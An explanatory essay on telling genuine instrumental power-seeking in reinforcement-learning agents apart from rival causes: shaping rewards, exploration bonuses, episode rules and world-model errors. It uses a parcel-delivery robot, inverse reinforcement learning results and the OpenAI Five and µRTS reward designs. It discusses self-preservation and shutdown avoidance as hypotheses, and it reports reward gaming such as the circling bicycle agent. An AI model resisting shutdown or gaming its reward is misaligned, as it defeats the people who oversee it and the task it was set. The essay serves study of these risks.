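# Confounds in tests for power-seeking: shaped rewards, exploration bonuses, environment design and world-model errors

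## What it means to say that an agent seeks power for instrumental reasons

In research on artificial intelligence, power-seeking is behaviour by which an agent gains or keeps resources. A resource is anything that lets an agent do more later, including tools, territory, energy and the agent's own continued operation. A robot that stocks up on batteries seeks power in this sense, and so does a program that stops its operator from switching it off.

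Such behaviour worries some researchers because an agent may collect resources to help with whatever else it is trying to do. If so, agents with quite different goals should all collect them, whether or not their designers intended it. There are more mundane possible explanations, such as that the designers rewarded the agent for collecting the resource, perhaps by accident, or that the agent is acting on a bad forecast. Telling these explanations apart takes some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards.

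### States, actions and rewards

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe the standard setting as a loop. At each step the agent receives the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in every state, and the agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward over the long run.

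A long run of rewards needs some weighting of early against late. The discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, supplies it. The agent maximises the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

so that a reward k steps ahead counts for γ^(k−1) of its face value. With γ at 0 only the very next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1 the agent becomes more farsighted. The value of a state is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy.

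Discounting conventions differ by one factor of γ, which shrinks every option equally and so never changes which one is best. In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, a reward of 1 after 15 steps, with γ = 0.99, is worth 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86. Murphy also interprets discounting as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step, which is relevant to shutdown. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore behaves as if it had about ten steps left.

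Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty cans around an office and whose battery charge is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, return to its base and recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat during a search and someone has to rescue it. Depending on how likely the battery is to run flat, the best policy may include recharging, even though recharging itself brings no reward.

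### Planning with a world model

Some agents act directly from a learned policy. Others plan, meaning they compare possible courses of action before choosing one, which requires predicting what each action will lead to. The program AlphaZero searches through positions in Go, chess and shogi using the true rules to make these predictions, while its successor MuZero learns its own predictor from experience. A learned predictor of this kind is called a world model, and the procedure that uses it to look for good actions is called the planner.

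*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the agent PlaNet as an example. PlaNet first estimates the current state from its observations so far. It then generates many candidate action sequences, predicts the trajectory that would follow from each using a learned transition model, and estimates each trajectory's total reward using a learned reward model. It uses these estimates to refine the candidates. Planners of this kind commonly carry out only the first action of the best sequence, then plan again from the resulting state.

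An agent can also use its world model in the background, generating imaginary experience to train a policy that then acts quickly without search. Both arrangements share a weakness, which is easy to see in Murphy's notation, where J(π, M) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in world M. The designers care about J(π, M_env), where M_env is the real environment, but the agent maximises J(π, M̂), where M̂ is the learned model. The two are equal if M̂ is accurate, but if it is wrong somewhere, a plan can score very well in the model and poorly in the real environment.

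### Means and ends

An instrumental subgoal is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal, and would drop if it stopped helping. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, give the example that people may want money because it buys paintings, but want a painting because they find it beautiful. Philosophers have long drawn a similar distinction between what has value "for its own sake" and what does not (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*). In reinforcement learning, the nearest thing to a goal valued for its own sake is the task reward, which is the reward before anyone adds anything to speed up learning, and which defines what the agent is meant to achieve.

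Most of the difficulty in saying that an agent seeks power for instrumental reasons lies in the phrase "for instrumental reasons". Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, call an action instrumental to an objective when it helps achieve that objective. This is a good definition of usefulness, but it leaves open why the agent took the action. An agent can also keep pursuing a means after it has stopped being useful. Ngo and colleagues recount an experiment in which agents earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key per box. During training there were more boxes than keys. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agents kept collecting keys, even though most of the keys could no longer open anything. Before the reversal, an observer could not have distinguished an agent that collected keys in order to open boxes from one that simply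 collected keys.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a similar drift, which they call intrinsification. A person who has spent years earning money to buy things may end up saving it with nothing in particular to buy. They think a reinforcement learning agent could feasibly acquire new ends in the same way.

### The claim under test

An early paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Later writers use the term instrumental convergence. A convergent instrumental subgoal is useful for a wide range of final goals. The standard example is staying switched on, usually illustrated with a coffee-fetching robot popularized by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The robot cannot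 fetch coffee if it no longer exists, so even this simple task gives it a reason to keep running.

Stated as a prediction, the claim is that agents with many different goals will gather resources and avoid shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known formulation in 2012, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides into two propositions. The first is that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad accepts that people often infer the second from the first, but denies that it follows. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

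Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function (a score for every possible final outcome) at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asks whether the agent would more likely than not pursue a given thing. He concludes that the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth", but doubts that it predicts much, because we often cannot tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Turner and colleagues prove a related result for optimal policies in environments with certain symmetries.

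Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than they seem to. Tarsney assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent does pursue what is useful, because its utility function already includes any scruple about robbing banks. Thorstad doubts whether real agents will have goals that lack such scruples. Formal work on random goals can't settle that, which is one reason to look at what trained agents do.

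Similarly, self-preservation helps with many goals, so agents with many different goals are likely to avoid shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that this is not enough to predict catastrophe, because each agent has a set of goals rather than a single one, and if avoiding shutdown would cause a catastrophe, the catastrophe would also set back many of those goals. Experiments with tools and batteries in simulated rooms bear only on the more modest claim that agents pursue resources and continued operation because these are useful.

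Hendrycks and colleagues support the modest claim with the example of the hide-and-seek agents trained at OpenAI. The hiders learned to build shelters out of movable objects, although they were rewarded only for evading the seekers. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that there was "no direct reward" for using tools, and conclude that the agents must have learned tool use as an instrumental goal.

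### Four other explanations

The inference may be right. But a reward written expressly for the tool is only one of the things that could make an agent pick it up, and a full list of rivals is longer:

- A shaping reward, which designers add to the task reward to make learning faster, may pay the agent for acquiring the resource.
- An exploration bonus, which is extra reward for states that are new, surprising or rarely visited, may lead the agent to the resource or give it a reason to keep running.
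- The task reward itself, or the rules for when an episode ends, may pay the agent for holding the resource or for surviving.
- The planner may rely on an error in its world model that makes the resource look more useful than it is.

Sutton and Barto warn against the kind of reward that produces the first of these. They write that a chess program should earn reward only for winning, because a program that also earned reward for capturing pieces might find ways to capture them even if it lost the game. Knowledge about how to win belongs elsewhere, for instance in the policy the agent starts with.

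Their can-collecting robot is an example of the third. It recharges only because it gets a reward of −3 when its battery runs flat and it has to be rescued. If that reward were 0, the robot would never have a reason to recharge. A rescue refills the battery in one step, just as recharging does, so a robot that searches on a low battery either ends up where recharging would have put it or collects some cans and still has a low battery. The second outcome is at least as good as recharging, because having a full battery instead of a low one is never worth more than the cans from one search. The penalty is sensible, since somebody has to fetch the robot, but it means the recharging isn't evidence that agents come to value energy without being rewarded for it.

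An action can have more than one cause. Turner and colleagues note that avoiding virtual death in Atari games helps an agent both complete the game and satisfy curiosity.

This matters most for agents that plan with a world model. Some safety proposals rely on such planners staying within set limits, and a developer who tests for that can misjudge a violation in two ways. Suppose the planner takes a resource it was not supposed to touch. If a stray bonus caused this and the developer blames instrumental reasoning, they will discard a usable planner. If the planner took the resource because it helps, and the developer dismisses the episode as a bug in the reward, they will miss the warning and the behaviour will recur wherever the resource is useful.

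These cases also need different repairs. Ngo and colleagues observe that a better transition model would probably reduce a planner's incompetent mistakes, but that if its reward model is biased, better predictions can make it pursue the wrong goal more competently. Similarly, with resources, improving the world model should stop a planner from chasing a battery that the old model overrated, but it will also make the planner more reliable at fetching a battery that really does help.

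### A robot and a battery

In a simple example of instrumental power-seeking, a robot receives a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel and nothing for anything else. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward at step t is multiplied by 0.9 to the power t − 1. The direct route takes two steps and fails 40% of the time, with no second try. If the robot first makes a detour to fetch a battery, the delivery always succeeds but arrives at step three.

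| Route | Steps | Chance of delivery | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 60% | 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4 |
| Detour for the battery | 3 | 100% | 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 |
| Direct, if it never failed | 2 | 100% | 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 |

With the direct route as unreliable as it is, the detour is better by 2.7. The battery itself earns nothing, and the robot fetches it only because a delivery at step three is worth more than a 60% chance of one at step two. The detour is therefore instrumental. (It need not be convergent. For that, the battery would have to help with a wide range of other goals too, and one robot with one parcel cannot show that.)

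The detour's advantage depends on p, the probability that the direct route succeeds. The direct route is worth 9p, so the detour is better when p is below 0.9. At p = 1 the battery is useless and fetching it lowers the expected value by 0.9, so a robot that maximises the delivery reward and predicts both routes correctly will leave it where it is. If a robot that predicts both routes correctly fetches the battery anyway, it must have a reason other than the delivery.

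## Why the same behaviour fits several explanations

The parcel robot fetches a battery because its direct route often fails. Someone who only watched it drive could not know this, because at least two other robots would drive in the same way. One has a direct route that never fails, and predicts this correctly, but earns a reward of 3.6 for picking up the battery on the first step of the detour. The other also has a direct route that never fails, and earns nothing for the battery, but its world model wrongly predicts that the route fails 40% of the time. (What a robot "believes" here is simply what its world model predicts.)

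| Robot | Reward for the battery | Direct route really works | Robot believes it works | Value of direct route to the robot | Value of detour to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful battery | 0 | 60% | 60% | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Rewarded battery | 3.6 | 100% | 100% | 9.0 | 3.6 + 8.1 = 11.7 |
| Mistaken belief | 0 | 100% | 60% | 5.4 | 8.1 |

All three robots take the detour, and a robot that always takes the detour never shows an observer how reliable the direct route is. It never finds out for itself either, so a mistaken belief can last indefinitely. Robots that occasionally pick the worse route would be no easier to tell apart. Each of the three prefers the detour by 2.7, so if they slip more often when the margin is small, they will all slip equally often. (Any battery reward above 0.9 would produce the detour. The figure of 3.6 makes the margins equal.)

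Suppose the observer tests the direct route separately and finds that it never fails. Then the battery is useless, but the robot could be fetching it either because it is rewarded for doing so or because it wrongly believes the route can fail. If the route fails 40% of the time, the battery is useful, but the observer still can't tell whether the robot also earns a reward of 3.6 for fetching it, because it would fetch the battery either way.

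How an agent plans is also unknown. If the direct route works 60% of the time, a robot rewarded only for deliveries detours to fetch the battery at any discount factor above 0.6. A robot following a fixed routine of fetching the battery and then delivering the parcel would behave the same way without comparing the routes.

### Many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for a reward R that depends only on the state. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

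(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy π and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state to an agent that follows π. So the inequality means that switching to a would not raise the average value of the next state, whatever state the agent is in.

Conditions of this kind hold for a whole region of reward functions. If the direct route works 60% of the time and a delivery earns a reward of 10, the detour is optimal for any battery reward of −2.7 or more, so the robot would fetch the battery even if picking it up gave a reward of −2.5. The region always includes R = 0, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero.

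Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh note that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each state's reward, only changes the units. The ambiguity matters when the possible rewards would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may carry a reward, or a second square, y, may carry a smaller one, with the agent passing through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. The agent's behaviour in the original maze fits both explanations, but adding walls can help distinguish them. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, then y also carries a reward.

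An agent that always takes its best action reveals only which action is best. If it sometimes errs, and errs less often when the error would cost more, its behaviour contains more information. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents like this, whose objective includes a bonus for keeping their choices somewhat random. They supposed that the observer knows the policy, the dynamics (the probabilities of what follows each action) and the discount factor exactly. Even so, the observer can pick any function v that assigns a value to each state, and exactly one reward will both produce the observed policy and make v the agent's true value function:

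r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a|s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that this leads to state s′, the sum is over all next states, and λ is the weight of the randomness bonus. The terms in v have the same form as potential-based shaping, one kind of shaping reward. With ten states and four actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy determines only 30 independent numbers, so the ten values of v are left free.

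The formula leaves open whether the agent seeks a battery as a means or as an end. The battery's instrumental value would appear in v, which measures what the agent can expect from a state onwards, but the policy doesn't determine v. If v is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to r = λ log π(a|s). Each action then affects the agent's reward only immediately, and the actions it rarely takes have the lowest rewards. On this reading, no agent acts for instrumental reasons, even when a battery would help it later.

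Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this reward fits the observed behaviour perfectly without being the true reward. More generally, they show that rewards that fit equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour under new dynamics. An agent with the reward λ log π would keep the same habits under any dynamics, whereas a robot that only wanted to deliver parcels would stop fetching batteries once it learned that the direct route had become reliable.

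### When the way of planning is unknown too

These results assume that the agent is good at getting reward, apart from some randomness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption because they want to infer what people value, and people make systematic mistakes. They represent a person as a reward and a planner, where a planner is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. Every reward then fits every policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs the policy the person follows.

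The natural reply is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any:

- a reward of zero for everything, with the planner that ignores it;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward;
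- a reward of −1 for whatever the person actually does, with a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward.

Any pair that explains the policy can generate it, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the absurd pairs, so no absurd pair can be much longer than the shortest explanation. Reversing both halves of a sensible pair also adds little length. A robot that gets −10 for a delivery and seeks the lowest total would score the direct route at −5.4 and the detour at −8.1, so it would take the detour. It would make the same choices as the ordinary robot in every environment, so no amount of observation could tell them apart.

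All this assumes a reasonable programming language, in which those few lines really are few. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. They support this by describing how messy human biases are and how much people disagree about what counts as rational.

The developer of an artificial planner can read its code to see whether it seeks high rewards or low ones, so the result matters more for a neural network that maps observations directly to actions, with no separate planner to inspect. Even for such a network, the reversed pair doesn't affect the question about batteries, because the battery is still a means to a delivery. The pair that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does is a bigger problem, because it treats everything the agent does as an end in itself.

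### Mistaken beliefs look like strange motives

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the agent knows the true dynamics. An observer who assumes this about the mistaken robot, whose direct route never fails, has to conclude that the robot values the battery itself at 0.9 or more.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) gave people tasks with known rewards and inferred their beliefs about the dynamics by finding those that would make their actions close to optimal. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites counted as a separate task. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The fitted beliefs described a game slower than the real one, and they explained the players' actions better than the real physics did.

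Reddy and colleagues checked the fitted beliefs by using them to infer where each player was trying to go, then having the computer choose the thruster that would really take the craft there. Players landed more often and crashed less, and their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped by itself, so the better landings are only indirect evidence that the fitted beliefs were the players' own. A simulation was a cleaner test because the experimenters chose the false beliefs themselves. In it, a standard method recovered the wrong rewards when it assumed true beliefs, but accurate ones when given the inferred beliefs.

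The method needs known rewards. Reddy and colleagues report that without them it is usually too difficult to learn the right beliefs. Even with them, a single task isn't enough, because someone who believed that every action leads straight to the target could rationally do anything. Using several tasks rules this out, since the same beliefs have to explain the person's behaviour on all of them.

### Watching the agent in several environments

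When one environment is not enough to tell the explanations apart, an experimenter can use more. Amin and Singh prove that if the experimenter can choose any dynamics, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The experimenter first finds the states with the highest and lowest reward through a knockout tournament, in which the agent chooses between staying in one state forever and moving to another. Then, in every other state, the agent chooses between staying put and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows where that state's reward lies between the two extremes.

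The procedure identifies the reward up to scale and shift, assuming that the agent acts optimally in every environment and that its reward depends only on the state. Even then, a constant reward can never be ruled out, because an agent indifferent to everything might happen to behave like one whose reward favours batteries.

Real experimenters have less freedom to change the environment. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only move walls in a ten-by-ten maze, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried many ways of inferring the rewards from behaviour in a single maze, and even the best method misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

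Cao and colleagues need only two environments, because they consider agents whose occasional errors reveal more about the reward. If two such agents have the same reward but different discount factors, or face sufficiently different dynamics, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a condition for "sufficiently different" that an experimenter can check by computing the rank of a matrix. They also show that changing the discount factor alone suffices when the available actions differ enough in where they lead.

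The battery example shows why the discount factor helps. Suppose the experimenters lower it from 0.9 to 0.5 and let each robot plan again:

- With a useful battery, the direct route is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.0 and the detour 0.5² × 10 = 2.5, so the robot goes direct.
- With a rewarded battery, the direct route is worth 5.0 and the detour 3.6 + 2.5 = 6.1, so the robot still fetches it.
- With a mistaken belief, the robot's figures are 3.0 and 2.5 again, so it goes direct.

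An impatient robot won't wait for a benefit that arrives at step three, but it will still take a reward that arrives at step one. Making the robot impatient therefore distinguishes the rewarded battery from the other two cases. It can't distinguish a battery that is useful from one the robot wrongly believes is useful, because the robots in those two cases have the same reward and beliefs and differ only in whether the beliefs are true.

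Changing the dynamics has a related weakness. The theorems of Cao and colleagues and of Rolland and colleagues apply to agents that plan with the true dynamics of each environment. If the experimenters make the direct route reliable but the robot's world model still represents it as unreliable, the robot will keep fetching the battery and will appear to be rewarded for doing so.

The observer also has to know the agent's discount factor. In a toy domain with two agents, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found, for every pair of assumed discount factors, a reward that reproduced both agents' behaviour, but about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. The form of the discounting also matters. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that if an agent does not discount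 exponentially, two rewards can produce the same behaviour in that agent but have different optimal policies under standard exponential discounting.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that if some part of the environment changes independently of the agent and everything else, no number of observed agents identifies the reward completely. This is less serious than it sounds. If a robot can't influence the weather, nobody could tell from its behaviour whether it receives a reward for sunshine, but for the same reason, that reward would never lead it to fetch a battery.

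### When the experimenters wrote the reward

A developer might reply that none of this applies in a laboratory, where researchers write the reward themselves and don't have to infer it. If the code gives a reward of 10 for a delivery and nothing for a battery, the robot isn't fetching batteries because fetching them is directly rewarded.

When a planner scores its plans with the developers' own reward function, we know what it is maximising. This removes most of the ambiguity about its behaviour, and the remaining question is whether its beliefs are true. But a planner with a learned reward model, such as PlaNet, maximises a prediction of the developers' reward function, and that prediction can be wrong in situations that training did not cover.

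The gap is wider with a trained policy. The written reward determines what behaviour training reinforces, but the policy need not use it to choose actions. Suppose the direct route failed 40% of the time throughout training. A policy that always fetches the battery before delivering the parcel has an expected value of 8.1, and so does one that would fetch the battery only when it helps. The training signal doesn't favour either policy, and they behave differently only when the battery stops being useful. The agents that kept collecting keys they could no longer use are an example. How often training produces such policies is an empirical question that can't be answered by reading the reward function.

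The written reward also doesn't show what an agent believes about situations it has not met. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows what the AI is maximising, and the AI correctly predicts the effects of both treatments on the patients in its training environment. Treatment A works for 40% of them and treatment B for 60%. Now the AI has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that make the same predictions in training but different ones for these new patients. In one, A works for 20% of them and B for 80%. In the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%. The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.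 In other cases the observer can rule out some choices, and this is easier when the new condition was already common in training.

Still, a known reward lets experimenters work backwards to beliefs, as in the Lunar Lander study. Rawat and Rust mention research on professional tennis players that assumes a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some further assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, researchers can infer from the direction of the serves how players think each direction affects their chances of winning. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives an algorithm that extracts an approximate world model from an agent's policy and goals. The approximation improves as the agent gets better or can achieve more complex goals, so the algorithm would recover little from a robot with one simple errand.

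Even when an observer knows an agent's optimal actions for every possible reward that depends on the current state and action, different world models can fit all of those actions (Batra 2026, *From Optimal Actions to World Models*). With ten states and four actions, a world model has 360 free parameters, and the optimal actions typically leave 90 dimensions of variation undetermined. Rewards that also depend on the next state usually remove this ambiguity, because they let the experimenter offer the agent bets on what will happen.

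A bet of this kind would work on the parcel robot, if it can plan for a new reward. The experimenters replace the usual delivery reward with a choice between a guaranteed reward of 8 and a reward of 10 that the robot receives only if an attempt on the direct route succeeds. Both rewards would arrive at the same step. A robot that believes the route works 60% of the time takes the 8, and one that believes it always works takes the bet. The experimenters can then compare the robot's belief with how often the route really works, to tell whether the battery is useful or the robot is mistaken about the route.

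## Shaping rewards that pay for resources

If the parcel robot starts by moving at random, it may take a very long time to make its first delivery, and until then it has no reward to learn from. A shaping reward for picking up a battery can speed up learning if deliveries require one, but it may also give the robot an incentive, unrelated to deliveries, to fetch batteries. Whether it does depends on the form of the shaping reward.

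### Potential-based shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a form of shaping that avoids this side effect. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews their theorem and the work that followed. The designers attach a score Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives

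F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards along any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each for its delay:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, this reduces to −Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, the γᵀΦ(s_T) term shrinks towards zero instead, provided that Φ is bounded. The remainder depends only on where the agent started, so shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

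Suppose the parcel robot's designers set Φ to c while the robot holds the battery, and to 0 at all other times and at the end of the episode. With γ at 0.9, the detour brings these shaping rewards:

| Step | What the robot does | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks up the battery | 0.9c − 0 = 0.9c | 0.9c |
| 2 | Drives on with the battery | 0.9c − c = −0.1c | −0.09c |
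| 3 | Delivers the parcel | 0 − c = −c | −0.81c |

The total is 0.9c − 0.09c − 0.81c = 0. However large c is, the robot gains 0.9c at pickup and loses all of it by the time it delivers the parcel. The direct route doesn't involve the battery, so it brings no shaping reward, and the choice of route still depends only on deliveries.

A plain reward of 1 for picking up the battery has a different effect, because no later step subtracts it. Even when the direct route never fails, the detour is now worth 1 + 8.1 = 9.1, compared with 9.0 for the direct route, so the robot fetches a battery it doesn't need.

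Larger plain rewards can stop the robot from delivering the parcel at all. Suppose it can put the battery down and pick it up again, and earns 2 for every pickup. Fetching the battery once and then delivering the parcel is worth 2 + 8.1 = 10.1. Picking up the battery on every other step forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.81), or about 10.5, so the best policy never delivers the parcel. Under potential-based shaping, each pickup gains 0.9c and putting the battery down one step later loses c, which is also 0.9c after discounting, so repeating the cycle earns nothing.

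Ng and his colleagues had a real case in mind. In 1998, Bahrpeyma recounts, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with a shaping reward for progress. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the shaping reward over and over instead of reaching the goal.

Potential-based shaping can still help an agent learn, and a 2003 result by Wiewiora explains how. It applies to agents that keep a table of estimated values for each action in each state. An agent that starts with a table of zeros and receives potential-based shaping learns to act the same way as an unshaped agent whose table starts at Φ(s), as long as both choose actions by comparing their values within each state. Setting Φ to c for holding the battery therefore has the same effect as giving the robot an initial estimate that a battery is worth c, which experience can then correct. This fits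 Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge about how to win in the agent's starting point and not in its reward.

### Conditions on the guarantee

The theorem also has a converse. Among shaping rewards that depend only on a transition, no other form is safe in every environment (apart from trivial changes such as rescaling all the rewards). Other forms can be harmless in a particular environment, but a designer who has checked one there can't assume that it is harmless elsewhere. For example, a plain pickup reward of 0.5 does no harm if the direct route never fails, since the detour is worth 8.6 with the reward included and the direct route is worth 9.0. But if the direct route works only 93% of the time, it is worth 8.37, and the same reward makes the robot take a detour it would otherwise have avoided.

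Even potential-based shaping can change the robot's behavior if the potential isn't 0 when an episode ends. Suppose the designers forget to reset Φ to 0 on delivery, so a robot still holding the battery ends with a potential of c. The shaping rewards then add up to 0.9³c = 0.729c instead of 0. With c = 2, the detour is worth about 9.6, and the robot again fetches a useless battery.

Planners that look only a few steps ahead have a similar problem. If a plan stops after H steps, its shaping rewards add up to γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀), which favours plans that end with the agent holding the battery. A planner that looks one step ahead counts 0.9c for picking up the battery and nothing for setting out on the direct route, so it will fetch the battery for any positive c. The bias disappears if the planner adds an accurate estimate of the value after the last step, learned from the same shaped reward.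 That estimate is lower than the unshaped value by Φ(s_H), so once discounted it cancels the γᴴΦ(s_H) term.

Designers can also change Φ while the agent is learning, which lets them write some exploration bonuses in potential-based form. Each shaping reward must then use the value of Φ(s) from when the agent left s and the value of Φ(s′) from when it reached s′. An agent that learns from stored experience breaks this condition if it updates Φ(s′) but keeps the old Φ(s).

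### Gold in Dota 2 and harvests in µRTS

In practice, many designers use plain rewards. A well-documented example is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions of the video game Dota 2 in 2019. In the game, two teams of five heroes try to destroy a structure in each other's base. Heroes collect gold from small computer-controlled creatures and spend it on items that make them stronger, so gold is a resource and any competent player gathers it.

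OpenAI Five also received a reward for gathering it. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the full list of rewards. A hero receives 5 when its team wins, −1 when it dies, 0.002 for each unit of experience and 0.006 for each unit of gold. About 833 units of gold therefore earn a hero as much as winning the game. Several adjustments then change the exchange rate:

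- Every reward except the one for winning shrinks over the course of a game, by a factor of 0.6 every ten minutes. After 20 minutes it takes about 2,300 units of gold to match a win.
- Teammates share some of their rewards, and by the end of training they share them equally. One hero's gold then brings each of the five a fifth of the reward.
- Each hero loses the average reward of the opposing team. If both teams gather gold at the same rate, the rewards cancel, so only a lead pays.

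Discounting matters more than any of these. Berner and colleagues express the discount factor as a horizon of H seconds, so a reward t seconds away counts for about e^(−t/H) of its undiscounted value. They raised H from 60 to 840 seconds during training. At 180 seconds, a win half an hour away is worth 5 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.0002, far less than the reward for a single unit of gold now. Even at 840 seconds, it is worth only about 0.6, or roughly 100 units of gold. Early in a game, the heroes therefore had much less to gain from the distant win than from gold and the other nearby rewards it could help them earn, such as the 2.25 to 4.5 that every hero received for each enemy tower they destroyed.

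Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but they acknowledge that its guarantee doesn't apply. One departure is that a hero keeps the reward for gold after spending or losing the gold. The designers set a penalty of 0.6 for killing an enemy hero because the gold and experience from a kill already brought such a large reward.

It is hard to tell from OpenAI Five's play how much the gold reward mattered. Early in training, it tended to take large fights rather than build up resources. Later versions attacked when they were well ahead and gathered resources when they were behind. A team that valued gold only as a means of winning would play this way. But the shaped rewards could produce the same pattern, since a team that is ahead can earn more by destroying towers and a team that is behind can still earn gold safely. Berner and colleagues think the shaped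 reward probably influenced the style of play.

µRTS, a much smaller strategy game that researchers use as a test bed, has an even simpler exchange rate. Players harvest resources and use them to produce workers, buildings and combat units. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, gave their agents 10 for a win and −10 for a loss, along with 1 for each resource harvested, 1 for each worker and 4 for each combat unit. Ten harvests thus earn as much as a win, and Huang and colleagues note that an agent can earn more from this kind of behaviour than from winning outright.

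Huang and colleagues found signs that their agents learned to collect the extra rewards for their own sake. Agents trained the same way from different random starting points usually earned similar shaped rewards, but their win-loss records sometimes differed drastically. The researchers also compared agents that commanded one unit at a time with agents that commanded the whole map at once. The second group earned much more shaped reward. They built more barracks and combat units and harvested more effectively, using three workers where existing programs used fewer, but they did not clearly win more often. Much of the extra harvesting seems to have raised the shaped reward without helping the agents win. Because both groups had the same shaped reward, we can't tell from this comparison how much either would have harvested without it.

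### Retraining without the shaping reward

To find that out, researchers can train new agents on the task reward alone, keeping the environment, learning algorithm and amount of training the same. They train several agents with the shaping term and several without it, then compare how much of the resource each group gathers. If the agent is a planner that scores its plans directly with the designers' reward function, they can delete the shaping term and run the planner again.

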